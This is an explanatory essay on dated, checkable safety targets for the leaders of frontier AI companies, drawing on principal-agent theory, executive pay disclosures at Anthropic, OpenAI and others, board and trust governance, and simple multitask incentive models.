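# Short-term, checkable safety targets for the leaders of AI companies

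## What a safety target for a lab leader is

A safety target for the leader of an AI company is a stated result, with a due date, related to preventing the company's AI systems from doing serious harm. A board of directors, a regulator or the company itself can set the target, and someone then judges the leader or the company against it. An example is "Publish an outside team's test results for the new model by the end of June." "Take safety seriously" doesn't qualify, because it has no date and nobody could establish that a leader had failed to do it.

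A lab leader is a chief executive or other senior executive who decides how an AI company uses its money, staff and computing power and when it releases its models. The companies covered here build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level reached so far. Their leaders decide how much to put into safety research, which studies how such models could cause harm and how to prevent it. They also decide how much time to allow for evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do (such as break into a computer network) and how it tends to behave. The safety targets covered here fall due within about a year, and someone other than the leader can check whether the leader met them.

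### The agency problem

The case for safety targets starts from an old problem, which is that people who run things on behalf of others do not always do what those others want. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always act as the principal would have wanted. The principal can offer incentives and pay for monitoring, which in Jensen and Meckling's usage includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as direct observation. The agent can also spend resources to guarantee good conduct. Some gap still remains between what the agent does and what the principal would have wanted, and Jensen and Meckling call its cost the residual loss. A safety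 target is a form of monitoring, so it takes resources to run and can narrow this gap but not close it.

The gap persists largely because the principal cannot see what the agent does. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks. The owner sees only when the machine breaks, which also depends on luck. Tying pay to the breakdown date therefore exposes the repairman to risk he dislikes, so the owner has to settle for weaker incentives than would otherwise be best. In the paper's numerical example, the repairman puts in half the effort he would if the owner could watch him. Holmström then proves that further information about the agent's effort, even if very imperfect, can make both parties better off. This result is the theoretical basis for the idea that a board should check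 what a leader does about safety even when it can only check badly.

At an AI company, the agent is the chief executive, and the nearest principal is the board, the group of directors who oversee the chief executive. But the board is itself an agent of sorts, and the public, which wants to avoid catastrophes, has no contract with anyone at the company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, note that US corporate law, especially in Delaware, puts shareholders' returns first when safety and profit conflict, though it gives directors considerable discretion. Some AI companies are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this legal form does little on its own, since directors who care only about profit can treat the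 public purpose as a pretext.

A safety target can fail before it reaches the leader if the people who set it don't much want safety, so it matters who sits on the board. In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a former government adviser on AI standards, to its boards and to a safety and security committee, as Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*.

### Why AI companies are a hard case

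The repairman's machine breaks often enough for the owner to learn from the breakdowns, but the harms that people fear most from frontier models may come years after the decision that caused them, or never. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and a careless one runs 2 percent. The careless company will get through ten years without a catastrophe about 82 times in 100, against about 90 in 100 for the careful one. A board therefore learns very little from ten quiet years about which sort of leader it employs, and an annual bonus for "no catastrophe" would be paid to nearly everybody. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), a paper on process improvement, describes the manager's side of this problem.

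Managers are hard to hold accountable for very rare accidents. John Downer, who writes on catastrophic technologies, says this is because they stay in their jobs for only a few years and their strategies have to satisfy investors and quarterly earnings reports (quoted in Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

Much of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the company and have never used its products. Economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as "one giant negative externality". Insurance can sometimes make a dangerous company pay for such harm in advance, through higher premiums. Trout finds that this mostly doesn't happen for AI catastrophes, because existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap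 the payout on any single claim far below the policy's total.

Holding a model back for three months also gives a company's competitors three more months to work on theirs. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that one lab's caution does the public little good if its peers press ahead. According to Trout, competition pushes companies to fix faults that customers notice, such as models making up facts, because the fixes help sell the product, but preventing a rare catastrophe brings no comparable advantage. The findings of basic safety research also tend to spread to competitors who didn't pay for them.

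How much AI companies neglect safety is harder to show than why they might. Trout cites press reports of leading companies that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers thought safety research should have higher priority. The press reports are anecdotes, and the survey measured opinions about priorities rather than what companies spend. Trout also works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and he recommends mandatory insurance. His account of the incentives holds up without this evidence, but it establishes only a motive for neglect.

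### The five parts of a target

An example of a safety target is "An outside team will report on the model's safeguards by 30 June, or the company will delay the release." It has five parts, and most problems with real targets occur because one of these parts is vague or missing.

1. Whom it binds. Here it is whoever decides on the release, normally the chief executive. A target that binds only "the company" lets each executive point to another.
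2. What the checker measures. In this case, the delivery of a report. That is a long way from safety: a report that finds the safeguards full of holes would satisfy the sentence as written. A stricter board might require that the outside team try for an agreed number of hours and fail to get past the safeguards.
3. By when. The date is 30 June. The target also has to name the model. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times, in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". At that pace a twelve-month target could easily outlive the model its authors had in mind.
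4. Who checks. An outside team does, though somebody still has to confirm that the company gave it enough access and time to find anything.
5. What follows. The release waits. This is a release gate, a rule that nobody may release a model or train it further until stated conditions hold. Other possible consequences are lost pay, public embarrassment and dismissal.

The same five questions can be used to find what is missing from a real commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of oversight. These are internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent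 outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The four layers provide plenty of checkers. The accord binds companies, and their executives signed it. The auditors are to measure whether the controls work, but the four layers include no standard for how well they must work and no due date. As for consequences, the accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and Trump called it morally binding. Robinson wrote in the Los Angeles Times that it is "no substitute for hard law". He may well be right, but a board committee that wanted a checkable target could get one from the accord without waiting for a law, by adding a pass mark, a date and a consequence for failure.

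### Safety targets and deployment targets

A leader with a safety target nearly always has other targets too. A deployment target is a goal for building AI, releasing it or getting people to use it, such as a launch date, a number of users, or a capability milestone like a score on a programming test. These goals are easy to check, and investors and customers follow them without prompting from the board. If the leader in the example has also promised to launch on 15 July and the outside team needs until August, the leader cannot keep both promises.

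The two kinds of target compete for resources as well as for dates. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra computing power for safety must come from one of the other two. Taking it from customers gives them less service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one arrives.

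In Gan's baseline, safety work done early, with computing power taken from customers, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. These figures have no value as forecasts because they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. A more robust point is that a leader who must hit user and capability targets, but has no safety target, can most easily find extra computing power by taking it from safety work.

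Some companies outside the AI industry already pay executives for deploying AI, which gives some idea of how such goals look in a pay plan. In *AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty reports on about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026, the filings in which US public companies disclose executive pay. Only 58 companies, or 2 percent, had included AI in executive incentives, and most of these rewarded adoption and capability-building rather than financial results. He warns that a deployment measure may reward executives for rolling out tools that few employees use.

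The chipmaker Qorvo was one of the early cases. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI as a Performance Metric*, exploring and deploying AI tools had a 20 percent weight in a long-term Qorvo plan that pays in restricted stock units. Restricted stock is company stock, or a promise of it, that an executive cannot sell until certain conditions are met. When they are met, the stock vests, meaning it becomes the executive's own. Although the plan was long-term, Qorvo measured performance every year because, according to the Forum, multi-year targets are difficult to set in such a fast-moving field.

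Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a reason to delay a leader's pay. When valuable information about the leader's choices arrives late, the best contract makes pay depend on it, and short vesting periods make short-termism worse. This is compatible with short-term targets, since a board can check a target in June and let the stock vest years later.

### The dispute over what targets do

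People who favor checkable safety targets argue that leaders neglect what nobody checks. In their view, a lab leader already has firm, dated, visible goals for releases and revenue, but only good intentions for safety. Even a leader who isn't cynical will then give up a little safety each time a launch is close. A modest safety target would offset at least some of that pressure, and Holmström's 1979 result implies that even a noisy check is worth having.

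Opponents of these targets hold that leaders neglect whatever nobody checks. A leader's attention is limited, and the parts of safety that fit into a one-year target may not be the parts that matter most. Holmström uses the US bank Wells Fargo as a warning. The bank measured its branch managers' sales daily and tightened the goals, and some managers began opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties, lost its chief executive and badly damaged its reputation. A lab under similar pressure could produce evaluation reports on schedule while its researchers dropped the slow, uncertain work that no report covers.

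Both sides agree that leaders respond to checks, but they disagree about how much good safety work goes on unchecked today. If there is very little, a crude target will probably help, because it has little to displace. But a crude target could do real damage if a lab's most valuable safety work is unmeasured and its leaders support it out of conviction.

Holmström's theory poses some problems for both camps and doesn't settle the question. When two tasks compete directly for a person's time, and one is easy to measure while the other is impossible to measure, he advises attaching no incentive to either and relying on what the person would do without one. For a board that cannot measure safety, this means weakening the launch bonus before creating a safety bonus. A board can do that, but it can't remove the pressure from investors and rivals, so some strong incentive to deploy will remain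 whatever the pay plan. That is a reason to want at least some check on safety, even a poor one.

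## What AI lab leaders are paid for now, and who could change it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appears to pay its leaders no bonuses for launches or safety. It disclosed their pay in October 2026 in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Most of their pay is stock, which they receive mainly on the condition that they stay at the company.

### What Anthropic pays its leaders for

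Financial Express reported from the prospectus that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, received a package worth $17.96 million in 2025. It consisted of $654,167 in salary, $9.26 million in restricted stock units, $4.03 million in stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) and $4.01 million in other compensation, most of it for personal security. These items make up the whole package, so he received no annual performance bonus. Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president, received the same salary and stock, and $16.41 million in total. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received $720,250, nearly all of it salary. His stake comes mainly from 14 million options he received when he joined in 2024.

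One-twelfth of the Amodeis' 2025 stock units vest in February 2026, and more vest each quarter after that. None could vest until the registration statement for Anthropic's stock listing took effect. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) dates the listing to 19 November 2026, so that condition has been met and vesting now depends only on time.

The awards for 2026 have similar conditions but are much larger. In February the board gave each of the Amodeis 2,374,010 stock units, worth about $42 million at $17.66 a share, the price Anthropic used for the options it granted that month. Each also received 1.4 million options, and another 537,430 units followed in July. Rao received 1.9 million units and 1.1 million options. Salaries rose too, to $1.38 million for each of the Amodeis and $1.25 million for Rao.

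Neither Financial Express nor Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* mentions a safety condition on any of these awards. Although a short article can easily miss a clause in a long filing, it seems unlikely that both outlets overlooked one that could cost the chief executive tens of millions of dollars after a safety failure, because it would have been news.

Stock that vests only with time still gives a leader a reason to release models. Investors raise the price of an AI company's shares largely because they expect it to sell better models to more people, so a leader with a lot of stock gains from a successful launch even if no contract rewards one. The units that each of the Amodeis received in June 2025 counted as $9.26 million in that year's pay, and by December they were worth about $30.3 million.

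Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their personal equity in the company to charity, according to Mint. The pledge reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, but a higher price still lets founders who want to fund good causes give more. Anthropic's own giving could also grow with its valuation. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that the company is putting 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund and could dedicate more to the public good if its valuation reaches certain milestones.

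The rules for taking back pay don't cover safety either, at least according to press reports. Anthropic can recover pay under a clawback policy, but the only trigger Financial Express mentions is a financial restatement, which is a correction of the company's published accounts. An executive who misled the board about a safety test would not meet that condition unless the accounts were also wrong.

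The three executives signed severance agreements in October 2026. If the board dismisses one of the Amodeis without cause, Anthropic owes that person 24 months' salary, or about $2.8 million, and another 12 months of vesting on time-based awards. A board that wanted to dismiss a leader over a missed safety target would have to check whether missing the target counts as "cause".

### Altman, Musk and the large technology companies

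Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has almost no pay that a board could attach a condition to. His salary was $66,000 in 2024 and he holds no direct equity in the company, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). He may receive equity later, since a leaked table of OpenAI's shareholders lists his stake as "TBD", according to Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?* Other OpenAI leaders do own shares. The same article reports that the co-founder Greg Brockman acknowledged in court that his were worth about $30 billion.

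Altman has said that OpenAI will put its mission before its share price. If the price drops, "then it falls", he told Vanity Fair in October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for a stock listing that June (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*). The remark is weak evidence of what he would do if the price fell, because it is easier to be relaxed about that before the shares trade.

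A leader without equity can still have a financial interest in the company's growth. Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian article that relays Reuters, describes a court exhibit listing Altman's stakes in nine companies that have done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total, including $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion. Helion agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with energy, and Altman testified that he had recused himself on both sides of that deal. Faster deployment requires more electricity for computing, so a safety target that slowed OpenAI down could in principle cost him money through Helion, though the link is loose because Helion has no revenue yet.

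Elon Musk's pay depends on much more explicit goals. SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models, paid him $54,080 in 2025. It has also promised him restricted shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to Mint. The award that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk in November 2025 is more closely related to AI. Besides market value and profit, it rewards him for delivering a million humanoid robots, putting a million robotaxis into service and reaching ten million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, but none of these product goals measures accidents.

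Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, made $10.9 million in 2025, including $8.8 million for his security. By another measure, which includes changes in the value of unvested stock, he made $213.9 million. Mark Zuckerberg has for years taken a $1 salary at Meta, and his wealth there comes from shares he already owns. Courtney Yu of the pay data firm Equilar told Mint that founders like Zuckerberg can live off their equity and typically take little in annual pay.

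None of these conditions concerns safety. Anthropic's stock listing, Alphabet's share price and the market values of SpaceX and Tesla are financial. Tesla's robots, robotaxis and subscriptions are deployment targets, as is the Mars colony, which is unrelated to AI. Another condition is staying in the job, which a leader can do while neglecting safety altogether. Microsoft is a partial exception because, since 2024, it has based some of its senior executives' pay on progress in cybersecurity. Other industries seem similar, since the few AI goals Haggerty found in executive pay plans mostly rewarded adoption.

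### Who could set a safety target at Anthropic

The simplest way to set a safety target is for Anthropic's compensation committee, the directors who oversee executives' pay, to make part of the next stock award depend on one. This needs no new legal power. The committee consists entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Changing awards it has already made would normally require the executives' consent. One year's award is also a small part of what Dario Amodei owns. His 2025 stock units come to about 0.7 percent of the roughly 245 million shares that the prospectus lists for him.

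Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, chairs the compensation committee, according to a second Financial Express article titled *Anthropic IPO*. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that he also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, whose only other member is Chris Liddell, a former White House official. This overlap is useful because a director who hears that a safety test was late can raise it when the board next discusses pay. But neither man made his career in AI research, so they would need technical help to choose a meaningful measure.

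The directors who set a safety target could also lose money if it delays a profitable release, though far less than the founders would. Under a policy Anthropic adopted in September 2026, each outside director will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has no such stake. Designed to have five trustees, it exists to keep Anthropic to its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash and may not own Anthropic shares or receive pay that depends on the company's profits or actions, according to Financial Express. The Trust can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors through a special class of share that carries no claim on profits.

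But the Trust cannot set anyone's pay or dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. In 2023 an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. If the trustees wanted a safety target, they would have to persuade the directors they elect to set one, and replace them if that failed. The new directors could then set the target and, as a majority of the board, dismiss a chief executive who ignored it. This could work for a standing policy, but it is too slow and drastic a response to a single report that is six weeks late.

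Much depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which could protect the mission or make the trustees less independent of the people they oversee. Neil Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs a global health organization. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If he is right, the trustees would probably accept a sensible target someone else drafted but be less likely to propose one themselves.

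The founders have a separate source of power through Founder LLC, which holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote it, so Dario Amodei needs three of the others on his side. The founders can use this share to elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose and to defeat any shareholder proposal, including one for a safety target. Mowshowitz notes that the share keeps 50.1 percent of the votes however many new ones Anthropic issues, so selling more shares to the public won't weaken the founders' control.

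He also concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees have their own class of voting share for a few special matters, and he says its votes are almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. The employees who have pledged the most therefore have the most votes, and they may be less willing than other shareholders to override the Trust to raise the share price.

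Two details make it harder to hold Anthropic's leaders to a safety target. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors, so one of the people a target would bind helps choose who might set it. Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls a majority of its board seats, according to KSL. It is also unclear who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The directors would need a written rule on who decides before they could use a release gate.

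The law is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. A shareholder who bought stock after that warning would have trouble arguing that a three-month delay for safety was a surprise.

### Who could set one at OpenAI

OpenAI's commercial company is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. On paper, this gives the Foundation more power than Anthropic's Trust, which chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors.

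The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. The committee has these powers under a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general, who oversees charities in the state, when the company restructured in October 2025. The committee could therefore impose a target stricter than OpenAI's published rules, such as an outside test that a model must pass before launch.

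Altman normally decides whether an OpenAI model is safe enough to release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone designated in his place, makes the decision. If the committee does nothing, a release that Altman has approved goes ahead. To stop it, the committee has to learn of a problem and agree on it before the launch date, which is hard when a new model arrives every few weeks or months. A rule that no model goes out until the committee has confirmed a short list of facts would put the burden of acting on the company instead.

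Outsiders can't easily judge how willing the committee is to use its power. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that companies like OpenAI don't have to disclose very much. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, where, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

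The committee's power over releases matters more at OpenAI than it would elsewhere because Altman earns so little there and has no stock for the directors to cancel. If they ever grant him equity, they could attach safety conditions to it without asking him to give anything up, and they are unlikely to have a better opportunity.

The remaining sanction is dismissal, which OpenAI's board has tried once. It fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The episode shows that a board with full legal authority to remove a chief executive may be unable to make the removal last. It doesn't show what would happen if a board fired a leader over safety, because an independent review found that a breakdown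 in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal.

A safety target might have helped such a board a little. The directors gave a reason that employees could not check. If the directors could have cited a missed target that Altman had accepted in advance, and an outside team's report confirming the miss, some employees might have sided with them. Those who feared for their jobs or their stock would probably still have objected.

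### Companies with one controlling founder

At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, and SpaceX's recent stock listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times. The board of such a company can set a safety target, but the founder can replace directors who insist on it. He may well stick to the target, particularly if he has announced it in public, but the directors can't do much if he changes his mind.

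Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the votes, so the difference from a company controlled by one founder is one of degree. A single founder can decide alone, while Anthropic's seven founders have to reach a decision together, and the Trust chooses most of the board.

When a founder controls the votes, pressure has to come from outside the company, and it can take a long time. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. A sum that large may well change how a company behaves, but it came long after the decisions that caused the trouble. A target due within a year is meant to avoid that delay.

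### What European rules ask for

A regulator can reach companies whose boards are weak. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture, according to the Code, is that the staff who assess and reduce the most serious risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to assess those risks without bias and to discourage excessive risk-taking.

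That falls short of a safety target for a chief executive, because the passage is mainly about the staff who work on risk and sets no amount of pay, date or pass mark. It does give a regulator grounds to ask, for example, whether the person who signs off on a risk assessment would earn more if the model launched in June than in August. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in July 2025.

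### Making the safety team independent

A company could go further and protect its internal safety team the way legislators protect independent agencies such as the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve long fixed terms, the law allows the president to remove them only for cause, and the Fed pays for its own operations. Congress designed it this way so that a president couldn't lower interest rates before an election by threatening to fire people. A lab leader close to a launch has a similar temptation to pressure whoever runs the safety tests.

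Under such an arrangement, the head of safety might serve a fixed four-year term and report to a committee of the board. The chief executive could neither dismiss the head of safety nor cut the team's budget or computing power mid-year. The team would also need to be paid differently. OpenAI has advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post focused on AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Whoever takes that job may reduce the value of their own shares by delaying a launch. Fixed cash pay, like that of Anthropic's trustees, would remove the conflict, but it would be expensive because it would have to compete with OpenAI's stock awards, which average about $1.5 million per employee.

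The comparison with agencies is weakest on permanence. A president cannot repeal the Federal Reserve Act alone, but a board can withdraw its safety team's independence days after granting it. The company could write the protection into its charter, which normally takes a shareholder vote to change, but at Anthropic or Meta the founders control that vote. A promise to a regulator is probably harder to break, so OpenAI's memorandum with the attorney general may be worth more than a similar board policy.

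A company's head of safety would also be hard to hold accountable. This person might block a harmless model out of excessive caution or approve a dangerous one by mistake, and nobody would routinely review those decisions. Courts can overturn many government agencies' decisions, and Congress can question agency heads in public. The board committee could keep the right to overrule the head of safety, explaining in writing when it does, but any such right makes the safety team less independent.

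Independence can also cut the safety team off from the people it needs. The people who built a model usually know the most about how it behaves, and they talk more freely to colleagues than to inspectors. Researchers who design safeguards have to work alongside product teams every day, so moving all of a lab's safety work into a protected unit would be a mistake.

A checkable target needs much less protection than this. Only the few people who check whether the leader met the target need protection from retaliation, and the dangerous period is between their discovering that the leader missed it and the board hearing about it. A rule that they report directly to the board committee, and that only the committee can dismiss them, would remove most of that risk.

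## Which safety results can be measured within a year

Once a board has protected the people who check a target, it has to decide what they should check. It needs a number or observable fact that stands in for safety, because nobody can observe at the end of a year how much less likely a catastrophe has become. A leader whose pay or reputation depends on that measure will work on whatever raises it.

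In his 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", the management scholar Steven Kerr described how this goes wrong, with examples that included politicians, soldiers, doctors and the directors of orphanages. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, quotes two of Kerr's causes: people like simple standards that they can count, and they give too much weight to the parts of a job that are easy to see. Gibbons adds later cases, including the food company H.J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services, at some cost to the company.

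### When a noisy measure helps

Even a noisy measure of a person's effort is worth adding, but only if it provides information about that effort that existing measures don't (Holmstrom 1979).

In his Nobel lecture, Holmström illustrates the test with burglary insurance. Suppose a customer's precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglars take. The insurer then learns something about the customer's care from the fact of a break-in, but nothing more from the size of the loss. The best policy has a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest. A board can reason the same way when someone gets past a model's safeguards. If that person was a bored student rather than a criminal, the harm will be small, but the board learns just as much about the leader's precautions.

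Holmstrom's result doesn't establish how much a measure is worth, so an expensive one may still be a waste of money. He describes cheaper versions, such as checking at random or only after a bad outcome. Random checks work particularly well when each one is precise. For example, a board might have an outside team re-run two of a lab's twenty evaluations, chosen at random.

The larger difficulty is that a lab leader has many tasks, whereas the repairman has only one. A measure that is informative about one task can draw the leader's effort away from the others.

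### How large a bonus should be

Gibbons sets out a simple model with two tasks. Suppose that a lab's board pays its leader according to the model's score on a safety test. The leader can raise the score by fixing real weaknesses (task 1) or by training the model on the test's own questions (task 2). Call the effort on the two tasks a₁ and a₂. Then:

safety = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measure = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

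Each f is how much a unit of effort on a task raises safety, and each g is how much it raises the measure. The leader receives a salary plus a bonus of b for each point on the measure. The burden of effort on the leader is ½a₁² + ½a₂², so each extra unit of effort on a task is more tiring than the last. Uncertain pay is also a burden, usually valued in money at ½rb²σ², where r is the leader's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise.

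The best bonus rate follows in three steps.

1. The leader chooses how hard to work. Another unit of effort on task 1 earns bg₁ and costs a₁, so the leader stops at a₁ = bg₁, and likewise at a₂ = bg₂. The f's have dropped out, which means that a leader who cares only about pay ignores safety altogether.
2. The board adds up what the bonus achieves. Safety gained, minus the leader's effort and risk, comes to b(f·g) − ½b²|g|² − ½rb²σ². Here f·g is short for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and |g|² for g₁² + g₂².
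3. The board picks the b that makes this total as large as possible, which is b = (f·g) / (|g|² + rσ²).

Gibbons leaves out rσ² because he assumes in this model that the agent doesn't mind risk. The term comes from adding the risk premium in his simpler one-task model.

The numerator, f·g, is large when the work that raises the measure also raises safety. If the two kinds of work don't overlap, f·g is zero, and so is the best bonus. The first term in the denominator, |g|², reflects how easily the leader can move the measure. If a little effort raises the score a lot, the bonus per point should be small. The last term, rσ², lowers the bonus when luck strongly affects the result and the leader dislikes risk to their pay.

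In the example, fixing weaknesses raises both safety and the score, while training on the test questions raises only the score, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Without noise, the best bonus is ½, and the leader puts half a unit of effort into each task. Safety rises by 0.5 and the effort costs 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25, which is half of what the board could achieve if it could pay for fixing weaknesses alone. Doubling the bonus to 1 would eliminate the gain, because the leader would put a full unit of effort into each task, and the cost of that effort would equal the whole value of the safer model. If the score is noisy, with rσ² = 2, the best bonus falls to ¼.

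Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by its distortion, which is the gap between what raises the measure and what raises the outcome the board wants, and its risk, which is the noise in the measure. Gibbons, who draws on Baker's work, thinks distortion is usually more important. He also warns against choosing a measure because it has moved with the goal in the past. A company's earnings and share price can be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the economy, but a manager paid on this year's earnings still has a reason to neglect the long term.

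In a 1975 analysis of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control things. This is now called Goodhart's law. Suppose that careful labs have fewer reported security problems than careless ones. If boards start paying for low numbers of reports, some staff will stop reporting problems, and the number will no longer distinguish careful labs from careless ones.

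### The same bonus for two different leaders

Gibbons points out that his model assumes the tasks don't compete for the agent's attention, though in practice they usually do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Supporters of such schemes expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test.

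Holmström and Milgrom prove that if the work is worth nothing unless the unmeasured task is also done, the best contract of the kind they study is a fixed wage. This result favors the critics and fits Holmström's later advice to attach no incentive to either of two competing tasks. Holmström and Milgrom say their model suits pay over a short period, such as a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, which is about the length of the targets discussed here.

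An example with invented numbers shows what the result depends on. Suppose that a leader has 100 units of effort and that safety is worth √(m·u), where m is effort on safety work the board can measure and u is effort on safety work it can't. Safety is then worth zero if either is zero. A conscientious leader puts 50 units into each kind of safety work. A neglectful leader puts 10 units into each and the other 80 into launches.

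| Leader | No target | Strong bonus on m | Minimum of 30 for m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | m 50, u 50: safety 50 | m 90, u 10: safety 30 | m 50, u 50: safety 50 |
| Neglectful | m 10, u 10: safety 10 | m 60, u 10: safety about 24 | m 30, u 10: safety about 17 |

The strong bonus reduces safety by 40 percent at the conscientious leader's company and more than doubles it at the neglectful leader's. The results differ because the conscientious leader has to take the extra measured effort from unmeasured safety work, while the neglectful leader takes it from launches. The bonus could still reduce safety at the neglectful leader's company if it also displaced the little unmeasured work done there. With m at 60, this would happen once u fell below about 1.7.

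Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage assumes an agent who will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will willingly divide it as the principal asks. This reasonably describes the conscientious leader. The neglectful leader strongly prefers to spend the time on launches, because investors and customers reward them regardless of the pay plan.

A board often doesn't know which kind of leader it has. In that case, the last column of the table suggests using a modest minimum. This doesn't affect a conscientious leader, who already exceeds it, but it forces a neglectful one to do more. The minimum achieves less with a neglectful leader than the strong bonus would, because it gives that leader no reason to go beyond 30. That seems worth accepting to avoid damaging a company whose leader was already doing the right thing.

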